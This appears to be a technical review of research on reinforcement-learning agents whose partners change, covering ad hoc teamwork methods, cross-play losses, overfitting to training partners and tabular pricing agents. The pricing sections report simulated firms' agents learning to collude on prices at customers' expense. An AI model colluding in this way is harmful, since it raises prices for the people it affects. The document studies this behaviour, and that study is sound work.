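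To test whether fixed-share mattered, the researchers removed only the sharing step, which turned the update into Hedge. In the test described earlier, this version failed to revise its belief and earned less after a partner with different task preferences took over at step 1,200 of 2,400. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, an earlier paper by the same team (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), calls this version's bias towards the first partner "irrecoverably strong".

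The agent may have failed to recover only because the switch came so late. If evidence about the two partners builds up at similar rates, an agent that has spent 1,200 steps with the first needs about 1,200 with the second before it considers both equally likely to be its current partner, and by then the episode is over. If the switch had come at step 200, the same agent might have recovered with most of the game left.

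This experiment is good evidence for the third and fourth premises, because the two versions differed only in how they updated their beliefs. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because the researchers wrote the updating rule by hand, and a network that learned its own rule for responding to partners might not behave like Hedge.

TALENTS also did well with partners that did not switch, including people. When its training data came from agents with varied task preferences, it scored 842 with unfamiliar partners in the open kitchen, compared with 470 for a cooperator trained directly with the same population. But in a kitchen that forces a strict division of labour, TALENTS scored 57 and the directly trained cooperator scored 79. The performance of TALENTS also depended on the number of strategies. It scored 866 with 11 strategies but only 649 with 16, about the same as the 651 it scored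 with a single strategy, which left it nothing to infer.

### Losses that favour a steady estimate

The assumption can also enter through the loss function that trains a network to describe an agent's partner. In MeLIBA, this description is a bell-shaped probability distribution over a few numbers. The loss falls when the network predicts the partner's future actions more accurately, but a penalty raises it when the distribution moves away from the previous step's. Zintgraf and colleagues say that this penalty encourages the estimate to change slowly.

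For a single number with the same spread σ before and after, moving the mean by Δ incurs a penalty of

Δ²/(2σ²)

The penalty for moving the mean by 1 is therefore 0.5 when σ = 1, but 50 when σ = 0.1. The more certain the agent is about its partner, the larger the penalty for revising its estimate, much as accumulated evidence makes a Bayesian learner slow to revise its beliefs.

However, the penalty applies only during training, so a frozen agent is not penalized for revising its estimate. It will be slow to revise only if training made it slow. If its training partners had often switched, the need to predict their actions would have favored faster revision. MeLIBA also gives each partner two descriptions, one meant to be permanent and one that can change from step to step.

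Zintgraf and colleagues tested a version with only the permanent description in Treasure Hunt, a game in which two players collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. One of the partners alternated between colours. The simpler version did about as well as the full one, even though a permanent description should not have been able to track this partner's changes. The researchers' explanation is that the description could also record which coin the partner had collected last. A description designed to stay fixed may therefore change during play.

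Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in VariBAD, a method that learns to reconstruct a whole episode from one estimate of the hidden conditions. If the conditions change partway through, the estimate may be an average of the old and new conditions that fits neither.

### Experience that goes out of date

Partner stationarity can also affect how agents learn their Q values when, like those of Leibo and colleagues, they treat their partners as part of the environment. This approach is called independent Q-learning. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show where this goes wrong by writing out the best achievable Q value with the partner's policy included. For two players, it is

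Q₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) [r(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) max Q₁(s′, a₁′)]

The first sum is over the partner's actions a₂, the second is over the next states s′, and the maximum is over the agent's next actions a₁′. If the partner's policy π₂ changes, so do the correct Q values.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating earns 3 points if the partner cooperates and 0 if not. The expected immediate reward from cooperating is 2.7 with a partner who cooperates 90% of the time and 0.3 with one who cooperates 10% of the time. An agent that learns from an equal mixture of the two estimates it at 1.5, which is wrong for both partners.

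Deep Q-learning has particular trouble with a partner that changes because it stores past experience in a replay memory and reuses it. The agent keeps training on examples of how its partner used to behave, whereas an agent without a replay memory may be able to follow gradual changes. Earlier researchers kept only recent experience or did not use a replay memory.

Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to keep using the replay memory. The first weights each stored experience by the probability that the partner would take the same action now, divided by the probability at the time. If a partner has gone from cooperating 90% of the time to 10%, an old example of cooperation gets a weight of 1/9 and an old example of defection gets a weight of 9. Weights this uneven can make learning erratic. The second method adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input, a short label showing when in training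 the experience was collected. Both methods allowed stable training in battles from the video game StarCraft.

Stale experience causes problems during training, usually over many episodes. It cannot directly delay the response to a partner switch once the agent has stopped learning, but it can leave the agent with Q values that average over several past versions of its partner. The weighting method cannot help after training because it adjusts how the network learns and requires knowing the partner's policy.

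### Whether trained networks hold such beliefs

The second premise requires a network trained by reinforcement learning to behave roughly like a Bayesian learner. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) show in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that networks can do this on a simpler task. They trained networks to predict the next digit in 256-digit sequences of zeros and ones, each generated by a biased coin whose bias changed at unannounced points. They then compared the networks with exact Bayesian predictors designed for the same patterns of change.

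In their best training runs, almost all the networks came close to the optimum, including recurrent networks and transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. They also learned to expect the pattern of changes in their training data. When the changes followed a different pattern, the networks did roughly as well as the exact predictor built for the training pattern, and were no longer optimal. This suggests that a network would learn to expect a partner to stay the same or to switch, depending on which it saw in training. But predicting digits is easier to learn than cooperation, because the network gets feedback on every prediction. An agent in Overcooked may wait dozens of steps for a reward that only partly depends on understanding its partner.

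Recurrent agents often infer less about their partners than they could. In Treasure Hunt, the best plan is to learn which colour the partner prefers and collect the others. MeLIBA scored about 10, while a plain recurrent agent trained by the RL² method scored 7.7 and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3. The plain agent's hidden state contained some information about the partner's type, but Zintgraf and colleagues suspect the agent had not learned to use it. RL² had come close to the optimum on Duan and colleagues' slot machines, so how closely a recurrent network approximates Bayesian inference depends on the task.

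What an agent learns about its partner also depends on whether the information is useful. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained two recurrent agents with the same variety of partners, but only one agent could assign its partner's tasks. When they used a simple classifier to predict the partner's speed from each agent's hidden state, it was much less accurate for the agent that could not assign tasks.

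*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) measured adaptation as an agent's average return in its last 20 episodes with a partner minus its average in the first 20. The gains were small on average for every method tested. If an agent has barely adapted to its first partner, a persistent belief about that partner is unlikely to explain its poor performance after a switch.

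The third premise also needs qualifying for real networks. A GRU, the type of recurrent layer that Mon-Williams and colleagues used, keeps each number in its hidden state between −1 and 1. It therefore can't keep a running total that grows without limit, so its confidence has to level off. This could make it recover sooner than an exact Bayesian learner. But a network trained only with constant partners could learn to settle on an estimate of its partner early in the episode and ignore later evidence, in which case it might never recover.

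An agent that remembers only its last ten steps forgets everything from before a switch within ten steps. In the two-type example, it would return to even odds about five steps after the switch, when half the actions it remembers come from each type.

A memoryless agent can't get stuck on a belief about its partner, but it can't form a useful one either. Genewein and colleagues prove that no memoryless predictor, however large, can in general match a Bayesian one, because the right prediction depends on what has happened so far. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a memoryless agent did worse than a recurrent one in Overcooked. The gap was largest when the agents could perceive only their own square and what they were carrying. In that condition, the recurrent agent made 9.43 soups per episode and the memoryless one made 1.08, though some of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of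 navigating a kitchen without sight or memory.

If a memoryless agent stops cooperating when its partner is replaced, the reason may be that it responds to what it sees in a way that suited the old partner but not the new one. Outdated beliefs cannot be the reason, because the agent has no memory of the old partner.

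## Teammates that suddenly change policy in cooperative games

Agents that train only with teammates whose policies never change should do worse when a teammate changes policy partway through a game. To measure how much worse, Zhang and colleagues tested six methods in four cooperative games, first with teammates that kept the same policy for the whole episode, then with teammates that changed policy without warning. Every method did worse with changing teammates. But in foraging, where they reported the scores in full, their own method's scores fell much less than those of the others. They call this method Fastap.

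### The games and the agents

The foraging game uses a six-by-six grid with three food items, and each agent sees only the squares next to its own. An item's level is at least the sum of the three lowest agent levels, so several agents normally have to collect it together. The return is the share of the total food value that the team collects, so the maximum is 1.

In the predator-prey game, three predators chase a faster prey around obstacles and earn 10 points each time they hit it. In cooperative navigation, up to four agents try to cover four landmarks without colliding. In the fourth game, a StarCraft battle, ten soldiers fight 14 enemies. Zhang and colleagues controlled seven of the soldiers, and the other three were the changing teammates.

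All six methods build on QMIX, a standard algorithm for training teams. In QMIX, each agent has a recurrent network that computes Q values from its own observations and past actions. During training, a second network combines these into a Q value for the whole team, in such a way that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then choose its own best action during play without consulting the others. Plain QMIX has a memory but no separate part for describing teammates. Four of the other methods add one:

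- LIAM trains each agent to predict its teammates' current observations and actions from its own history.
- ODITS trains one network to summarise the team's situation from the full state of the game, and another to approximate that summary from what a single agent can see.
- PEARL, originally a single-agent method, infers which task the agent faces from its recent experience.
- ESCP, also a single-agent method, was designed for sudden changes in the environment. It trains a network to identify the current conditions quickly and then keep its description of them steady.

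### How much cooperation the agents lose

The table gives the average return in foraging, plus or minus one standard deviation. Each interval between changes is drawn at random from the range shown.

| Steps between changes | Fastap | Fastap without clustering | ODITS | LIAM | ESCP | QMIX | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.642 ± 0.008 | 0.594 ± 0.015 | 0.637 ± 0.008 | 0.597 ± 0.029 | 0.618 ± 0.040 | 0.569 ± 0.033 | 0.507 ± 0.021 |
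| 5 to 8 | 0.562 ± 0.012 | 0.400 ± 0.020 | 0.352 ± 0.002 | 0.415 ± 0.026 | 0.404 ± 0.026 | 0.306 ± 0.038 | 0.288 ± 0.019 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.567 ± 0.001 | 0.444 ± 0.314 | 0.487 ± 0.022 | 0.454 ± 0.157 | 0.556 ± 0.125 | 0.444 ± 0.221 | 0.333 ± 0.000 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.484 ± 0.285 | 0.222 ± 0.133 | 0.416 ± 0.182 | 0.401 ± 0.078 | 0.514 ± 0.314 | 0.443 ± 0.205 | 0.205 ± 0.114 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.518 ± 0.136 | 0.366 ± 0.217 | 0.444 ± 0.314 | 0.388 ± 0.283 | 0.502 ± 0.120 | 0.353 ± 0.272 | 0.264 ± 0.066 |
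| Always 3 | 0.384 ± 0.272 | 0.246 ± 0.141 | 0.342 ± 0.118 | 0.362 ± 0.208 | 0.271 ± 0.157 | 0.222 ± 0.314 | 0.243 ± 0.172 |

QMIX fell from 0.569 to 0.306, a loss of 46%, when teammates changed policy every 5 to 8 steps. ODITS lost 45%, PEARL 43%, ESCP 35% and LIAM 30%, while Fastap lost only 12%. ODITS and Fastap scored almost the same with fixed teammates, so a test without changes would not have shown the difference between them.

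Some loss is unavoidable, but Fastap scored 0.562 under the same conditions, so QMIX could have avoided most of its loss. How much of Fastap's loss was avoidable is less clear, because the experiment had no agent that knew its teammates' policies and could show the best possible score. The scores cover whole episodes, so they don't show whether or how quickly an agent recovered after each change.

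The results at the other intervals are much less informative. When teammates changed every 2 to 9 steps, ESCP scored 0.514 and Fastap 0.484, but both standard deviations were around 0.3. Fastap's leads over ESCP at 3 to 6 steps and over LIAM at exactly 3 steps are also small compared with the standard deviations. At 6 to 7 steps, Fastap's scores barely varied, but ESCP's varied by far more than the gap between the two methods.

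Some of these rows may rest on very few test games. QMIX's score of 0.222 ± 0.314 is what three scores of 0, 0 and 0.667 would give, and two entries of 0.444 ± 0.314 match scores of 0, 0.667 and 0.667. Comparisons between rows are also doubtful. The average wait is 6.5 steps both when it ranges from 5 to 8 and when it ranges from 6 to 7, yet ODITS scored 0.352 in one case and 0.487 in the other. The 5-to-8 row is therefore the best evidence that Fastap copes better with change. In that row, Fastap leads LIAM, the best of the other methods, by 0.147, more than five times either method's standard deviation.

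In the other three games, Zhang and colleagues found that Fastap scored highest with both fixed and changing teammates, and it had the smallest loss in performance in most of the four games. In foraging and navigation, the number of teammates could change as well as their policies, so the losses might partly come from having fewer teammates. In predator-prey and StarCraft, every method lost performance even though the number stayed the same, so a change of policy alone is enough to reduce performance.

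### How Fastap works

Fastap first generates groups of teammates with an ordinary multi-agent training algorithm. It records some games with each group and trains a network to compress each game into 16 numbers that describe the group's behaviour. A second network is trained to predict the group's actions from the game's states and this description, so the description has to capture how the group plays.

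Separately trained groups often turn out to play alike. When Zhang and colleagues paired eight groups in cross-play, some that had never met scored highly together. Fastap therefore sorts groups into clusters by the Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from a story about a customer who either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at a new one. For the k-th group, the starting probabilities are

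P(existing cluster m) = n_m / (k − 1 + α)

P(new cluster) = α / (k − 1 + α)

n_m is the number of groups already in cluster m, and α, which was 0.5 in foraging, controls how readily new clusters form. Suppose the first eight groups have formed one cluster of five and another of three. The ninth group then has a starting probability of about 0.59 of joining the larger cluster, 0.35 of joining the smaller one and 0.06 of forming a new one.

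For each cluster, Fastap multiplies the starting probability by the probability that the prediction network assigns to the group's recorded actions if the group belongs to that cluster. It then chooses the cluster with the highest product. To be chosen over the cluster of five, a new cluster would have to make the actions more than ten times as probable. That isn't very hard, because the probabilities multiply over every action in a game, so small differences compound quickly. After sorting, teammates from different clusters scored poorly together, which suggests that the clusters captured real differences in behaviour.

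Next, Fastap trains the controlled agents with teammates drawn from these clusters. A global encoder, a network that sees the full state and everyone's actions, produces a short description z of the current teammates. Besides helping to estimate the team's return, it minimises

L = Σ_m E‖z_t − z̄_m‖² − log det R

The first term is the average squared distance between the description at step t and z̄_m, a running average for that cluster. It is small only if the encoder settles on the right description early in the episode and stays there. The second term keeps the clusters apart. R is a table of similarities between clusters, with entries exp(−κ‖z̄ᵢ − z̄ⱼ‖²) and κ = 80. For two clusters, the second term is infinite if their descriptions are identical, about 1.1 if they are 0.05 apart, and almost zero if they are 0.2 apart.

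The agents can't see the full state during a game, so each also has a local encoder that works only from its own observations and actions. Training pushes the local encoder's description to carry the same information as the global one, to settle quickly, as the global one does, and to contain enough detail to reconstruct what the teammates saw and did. The agent's Q network uses this description to choose actions. The global encoder is not used after training.

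Zhang and colleagues removed four components one at a time:

| Removed component | What changed in training |
|---|---|
| Clustering | Every generated group counted as a separate type |
| Local settling loss | Local descriptions no longer had to settle quickly |
| Link to the global encoder | Local descriptions no longer had to match the global one |
| Reconstruction | Local descriptions no longer had to predict teammates' observations and actions |

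Removing the clustering hurt performance most in foraging, while removing the link to the global encoder hurt most in predator-prey. Reconstruction helped only slightly. In foraging, the version without clustering scored 0.048 less than full Fastap with fixed teammates, but 0.162 less when teammates changed every 5 to 8 steps. This is likely because, without clustering, the loss forces apart the descriptions of teammates who play alike, so the encoder has to distinguish between them using little information.

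### Did Fastap train with changing teammates?

The paper contradicts itself about whether teammates change during training. According to its description of the method, teammates stay the same throughout each training episode and change only during evaluation. But the foraging results describe changes every 5 to 8 steps as the training distribution, and the paper says another experiment trains agents under this distribution before fine-tuning them with changes every 3 to 6 steps.

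The supplement supports the first account. In its training procedure, Zhang and colleagues draw one group of teammates and keep it for the whole episode. The distribution of waiting times appears only in the testing procedure, which draws new teammates whenever the wait runs out. Fastap therefore most likely trained with teammates that stayed fixed within each episode, and "training distribution" probably refers to the distribution used in the tests that tracked its progress during training.

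The fine-tuning experiment is hard to reconcile with this account. If the interval between changes played no part in training, changing the interval would have no effect, and the fine-tuned agents would only have had more practice. Their head start over untrained agents would then not show whether learning transfers between intervals.

### What this means for the stationarity explanation

Fastap lost less than the others, even though it most likely trained with one fixed group of teammates per episode and its loss rewards a description of them that stays constant. So assuming a stationary partner does not, by itself, make an agent slow to respond to a new one.

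The loss also favours an encoder that can recognise its teammates from very little evidence, which may explain the result. The penalty applies from the first step, and a foraging episode lasts at most 25 steps, so an encoder that needs ten steps is penalised for much of the episode. After a switch, a few observations of the new teammates may therefore be enough to change the encoder's description. This would be a lucky side effect, because nothing in the training required the encoder to revise an earlier description.

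Zhang and colleagues plotted the local descriptions over one episode. Fastap's description shifted soon after each policy change and stayed flat in between, while LIAM's lagged behind the changes and was unstable. The version of Fastap without clustering also reacted quickly, but its description fluctuated when teammates resembled one another. The stationarity explanation predicts LIAM's lag, although a single episode is weak evidence. LIAM lost a smaller share of its return in foraging than ESCP did, so a lagging description doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss.

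The settling loss also can't fully explain Fastap's success, because ESCP trains with the same kind of loss and still lost 35% in foraging. Fastap without clustering scored about the same as ESCP when teammates changed, so both quick identification and a clear set of types to choose from seem to matter. The experiment can't show whether practice with changing teammates would have helped the other methods, though Mon-Williams and colleagues' recurrent Overcooked agents did recover after such practice.

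Clearing an agent's hidden state at the moment of a change could show how much of the damage came from outdated memory. If QMIX then did much better, its memory of the old teammates caused much of the damage. If it did not, the more likely causes would be the positions the change left the agents in, or a policy that suited only some teammates.

### Planning agents and the cost of reacting quickly

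Earlier work on planning agents comes close to this test, because their beliefs about a teammate are explicit and an experimenter can alter them directly. Sarratt and Jhala's method of blending each update with the initial even odds, called RAPID, follows this rule:

new belief = β × initial belief + (1 − β) × updated belief

They set β to 0.85, which gives the initial belief most of the weight. With two robbers, the agent's belief in either target never rises above about 0.54, however long the teammate has chased it. A single move that makes sense only if the teammate is chasing the other robber is then enough to change which target the agent thinks is more likely. This is why the method responds quickly but also tends to overreact to errors.

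Even so, reacting quickly usually helped. The agents were compared in five mazes with three kinds of teammate: one that switched targets once, one that switched at random and one that never switched. The RAPID agent needed significantly fewer turns than the ordinary Bayesian agent in nine of the 15 comparisons, and significantly more in only one.

In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) instead gave a Bayesian agent a separate change detector. They tested it in a game where two predators had to capture the same one of six stationary prey. Attempting a capture locked a predator in place for the rest of the game, so one wrong guess about the teammate's target could make success impossible.

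The teammate planned a route to its target but chose its moves with considerable randomness. When all five moves are available (four directions and staying put), the formula gives the planned move a probability of only about 0.59. To detect a change of target, Ravula and colleagues recorded how probable each recent action would be if the teammate were chasing each prey. They arranged these probabilities in a grid with a row for each prey and a column for each time step. While the target stays the same, one row tends to have the highest probabilities, and after a switch the highest values move to another row. They trained a convolutional network, a type often used to classify images, to recognise this change.

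The detector needed a long window to work well:

| Window | Accuracy | Mean squared error in the time of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 steps | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 steps | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 steps | 22% | 4.2 |

When the teammate switched types during play, the pair finished sooner if the agent used a detector with a 20-step window than if it used ordinary Bayesian updating. With windows of 14 or 10 steps, the pair finished later than with no detector. A standard Bayesian change detector did worst. Ravula and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the probabilities of a teammate's actions change only when its type changes, although they also depend on the teammate's position.

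Discarding old evidence at the right time helped, which supports the idea that outdated evidence slows an agent down. But the detectors with short windows also slowed the pair down when the teammate never switched, presumably because false alarms erased useful evidence. The 20-step detector did no harm in that case.

The long window also delays detection, because the detector looks for a change at the window's centre. With a 20-step window, it detects a switch about ten steps late, which is too slow for changes as frequent as those in Zhang and colleagues' foraging game.

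### Later tests

More recent studies often describe teammates as changing or non-stationary without changing them during an episode. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a new method with LIAM and ODITS in foraging, predator-prey and Overcooked, and reported an average gain of 35% across the three games. But the study sampled teammates at the start of each episode, so the gain measures performance with unfamiliar teammates, not with teammates that suddenly change.

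*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) allows partners to join or leave during an episode of a game where robots chase evaders. It compares this with a condition that has three pursuers and two evaders throughout. Teammates and obstacles are unfamiliar in both conditions. The comparison is designed to isolate the effect of changing team size, which is a different problem from a teammate that stays but changes how it plays.

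The Overcooked experiment in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* comes closest to repeating the within-episode test. The agent had 1,200 steps to adjust to its new partner, compared with 5 to 8 in foraging, but the version without fixed-share still failed to adjust.

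## Conventions that work only with the original partner

An agent could fail even if it immediately noticed that its partner had changed, because it may have learned to cooperate only with the old one. When agents train together, each practises mostly in the situations that its partner's habits produce. A new partner with different habits can lead the agent into situations for which it has hardly trained.

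In the lever game, strangers fail because their conventions conflict. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses the Button Game to show that agents can also fail without such a conflict. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He could be right every time, with any Alice, by checking whether the number is odd or even. But Bobs trained in self-play learned only about the bulbs their own Alice used, and failed when a different Alice pressed a different button. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all the Alices.

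### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced joint policy correlation to measure how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. They calculated it from a cross-play table in which each entry is the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. If D̄ is the self-play score (the average on the table's diagonal) and Ō is the cross-play score, the average proportional loss is

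R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

The loss can't come from unfamiliar partners being weaker players, because each policy appears both on the diagonal and off it. If every policy contributed a fixed amount to the total regardless of its partner, the diagonal mean D̄ and the off-diagonal mean Ō would be equal.

The agents were deep networks that played on a grid with a limited field of view. In laser tag, a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44, while pairs of strangers scored 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, where players saw less of the map at once, the scores were 20.15 and 5.71, a loss of 72%. Laser tag is partly competitive, so these losses show dependence on a familiar player more than a failure to help a partner.

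In two other games, the same training method produced losses of only 0.3% when players just gathered apples and 2.2% when both had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games required no coordination. Agents trained together therefore need not become dependent on each other if the best action is much the same with any partner.

Training agents to respond to a mixture of increasingly sophisticated policies, starting with random play, cut the loss from playing with strangers to 5.5% on the smallest laser tag map and 15% on the largest. On the largest map, these agents scored slightly less with their own partners than the ordinary agents did (18.72 against 20.15) but almost three times as much with strangers (15.90 against 5.71).

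### Unfamiliar states and conflicting conventions

Agents can score poorly in cross-play because they meet unfamiliar states or because their conventions conflict, and the score doesn't show which. Gessler and colleagues separated the two causes in Overcooked. They recorded games between agents from ten different runs, saved every tenth state, and started later training episodes from the saved states. The agents still trained only in self-play, so they could become familiar with the states that arise with unfamiliar partners without practising with those partners.

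| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play with added states | Cross-play with added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, where a counter divides the players, the added states closed nearly the whole gap between self-play and cross-play. They closed more than half of it in Counter Circuit and about 40% in Coordination Ring. These states came from games among the same ten agents that were later paired in the test, so the benefit might be smaller with partners from outside that group.

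The added states helped much less in most of the new kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, where players have to communicate about which recipe to cook. In one kitchen, where players must work out a signal during the game, agents trained with added states scored 161 in self-play but −55 in cross-play. Self-play pairs had invented private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner may have seen an ingredient there many times and still interpret it differently.

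### Pricing agents that collude only with each other

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, measured the effect of new partners in a game small enough to analyse completely. Two simulated firms compete for customers by setting prices. Each can gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does, so the game is a social dilemma. "Cooperation" here means collusion, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense, so customers gain when it breaks down.

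The game comes from a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. In each round, both firms choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each agent sees only the two prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The agents use Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs for 2 million steps each and then froze them.

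They measured collusion with the index

CI = (p̄ − p_N) / (p_M − p_N)

where p̄ is the average price the agents settle on. The competitive price p_N, about 1.473, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price p_M, about 1.925, is what the firms would charge if they maximised their joint profit. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

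Pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669 on the index, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. When the researchers rematched frozen agents from different runs in 2,000 random pairings, the average fell by 80% to 0.134, or a price of about 1.53. Of the new pairs, 7.4% charged less than the competitive price.

Agents did no better with new partners that had previously settled on the same price as they had, and the index for these pairs was 0.138. The two agents had no shared way of returning to that price from other states. During training, each original pair explored less and less and eventually visited only a few of the 225 states. The table entries for the rest kept their starting values or reflected only a handful of trials. A new partner moved play into those states, where the agent's choices were close to arbitrary.

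### Why a return after a shock does not show a punishment rule

Calvano and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, that such agents collude by punishing price cuts and then forgiving them. In an impulse-response test, they forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm then cut its price too, and both prices later returned to their earlier level. If the agents were following a general rule, they would be reciprocators, and one would expect the rule to work with new partners too.

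Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern, with prices returning in 1,006 of the 1,024 pairs, but the return has a simpler explanation than punishment. Two frozen agents that each choose their highest-valued price always move from a given state to the same next state. Because there are only 225 states, they must eventually stay at one pair of prices or repeat a cycle, and either outcome is called an attractor. In 914 pairs, play reached the same attractor from every state, so prices would return after any disturbance, whether or not either agent was punishing the other.

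The price cut before the return looks more like punishment. But when the researchers forced one firm to raise its price, which did its rival no harm, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs. This does not rule out punishment, because a punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price.

A better test is whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable. A one-round price cut gained the firm 0.035 on average but later cost it 0.208, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best plan against each frozen partner, allowing for repeated undercutting. This plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The partner's response therefore deters a brief price cut but usually not the most profitable deviation.

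The agents also failed to sustain collusion with a scripted partner that kept its price high until they undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of them had undercut it. Because the partner was unfamiliar, this doesn't show how the agents would treat the partner they trained with, but it is evidence against their having learned a general rule for dealing with partners that punish undercutting. The researchers could write working punishment rules into a table of the same size, so the size of the table was not the obstacle.

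The same frozen agents recovered from almost every one-round disturbance when playing with their original partner, but lost most of their collusion when playing with a new one. Recovery from an isolated error therefore does not show that an agent can cope with a new partner.

### Learning after a rematch, and limiting what agents see

Calvano and colleagues had also rematched their agents, but let them keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the agents' profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds. These figures are not directly comparable with the price index, because 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit. Rematching agents with learning turned off tests how well their existing strategies work with a new partner, while leaving it on also tests how quickly they can build a new convention.

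Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran both kinds of rematch in a version of the game with 20 prices. Their profit-based index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 during training, depending on the firms' costs. With new partners, frozen agents earned about the competitive profit on average, however long they played. If the agents kept learning, a fairly high level of collusion returned, but too slowly to be practical in a real market.

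Agents continued to collude with new partners when each could see only its own last price. They learned to collude mainly when costs were high, and after their policies were frozen, they did almost exactly as well with new partners as with their old ones. Eschenbaum and colleagues explain that the restriction forces agents to learn simpler patterns, which fit the original partner less closely.

Another, more basic reason is that a frozen agent whose only input is its own last price will set the same sequence of prices whatever its partner does. Replacing the partner cannot disrupt it, but the same restriction makes reciprocity impossible, because the agent can't respond to a partner that undercuts it. A player who always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is robust in the same way.

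Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) found a similar contrast in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. When they gave frozen agents a new partner, profits fell by 0.33 if the agents could see their rival's last price and by only 0.02 if they couldn't, on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

The experiment mainly compared agents that kept one partner throughout training with agents that rotated among three. Keeping one partner raised profits by 0.27 on the same scale, so rotation made the agents collude less during training. In a version with purely tabular agents, those that had kept one partner lost 0.28 when they met complete strangers, and those that had rotated lost 0.18. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.26, so rotation may not have prepared the agents for strangers. Most of the loss seems to come from meeting any stranger, whether or not the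 agent had trained with a single partner.

### What carries over to deep networks

A table has separate entries for each state, so learning about one pair of prices does not directly change the entries for similar prices. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so it can apply what it has learned to states it has never visited. This may help it with a new partner, or it may lead it to apply an old habit where that habit does harm. A recurrent network also has too many possible hidden states for anyone to list its attractors. The 80% loss and the single attractor in nine pairs of ten therefore may not carry over to deep networks.

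The rematching test carries over to deep reinforcement learning, since it requires only frozen agents and new pairings. Deep networks also learned to collude in a repeated pricing game in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), in some runs faster than Q-learning.

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) provides older evidence that deep networks overfit to their partners in a cooperative game. The study used MADDPG, an algorithm that trains a separate policy for each agent, to train three agents to cover three landmarks. The agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, the third agent took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three.

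The researchers then replaced two of the agents with scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free for the third agent. When landmark 3 was free, the agents covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes, compared with 48% for the original team. They succeeded in only 5% of episodes when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free. These agents had no memory, so outdated beliefs could not have caused the failure. The third agent could see where its partners were but had almost no practice at covering a landmark other than 3.

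Matiisen and colleagues reduced the problem by shuffling the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could rely on another always taking the same landmark. These agents did about equally well with each other and with the scripted partners. Training several policies for each position improved results among trained agents, but they still did worse with scripted partners than with each other. Adding partners may therefore help little if they all follow the same division of labour.

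In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2026) tested rotating partners in a game where high-flying observers look for a target and drones with a narrow view catch it. Each role had three policies, one each trained with PPO, A2C and deep Q-learning, and the program picked one at random for each training episode. The comparison agents used only PPO. Both groups earned rewards of about 150 per episode in training and about 140 with unfamiliar teammates trained with a fourth method. Rotation gave no clear advantage and took three times as much training in total.

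This suggests that self-play does not always produce agents that depend on their partners. The drone game, like apple gathering in Lanctot and colleagues' experiments, may have little room for conflicting conventions. The three learning methods may also have produced similar behaviour, in which case rotating them would have added little variety.

### What rematching leaves out

One objection to all this evidence is that the new partners usually arrive at the start of a game, whereas a mid-episode replacement also leaves the agent with an outdated memory and a game already in progress. Comparing returns over the same number of steps in four conditions would separate these effects:

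| Condition | Partner | Starting state | Agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Normal | Empty |
| B | New | Normal | Empty |
| C | New | As the old partner left it | Empty |
| D | New | As the old partner left it | Still holds the old partner's behaviour |

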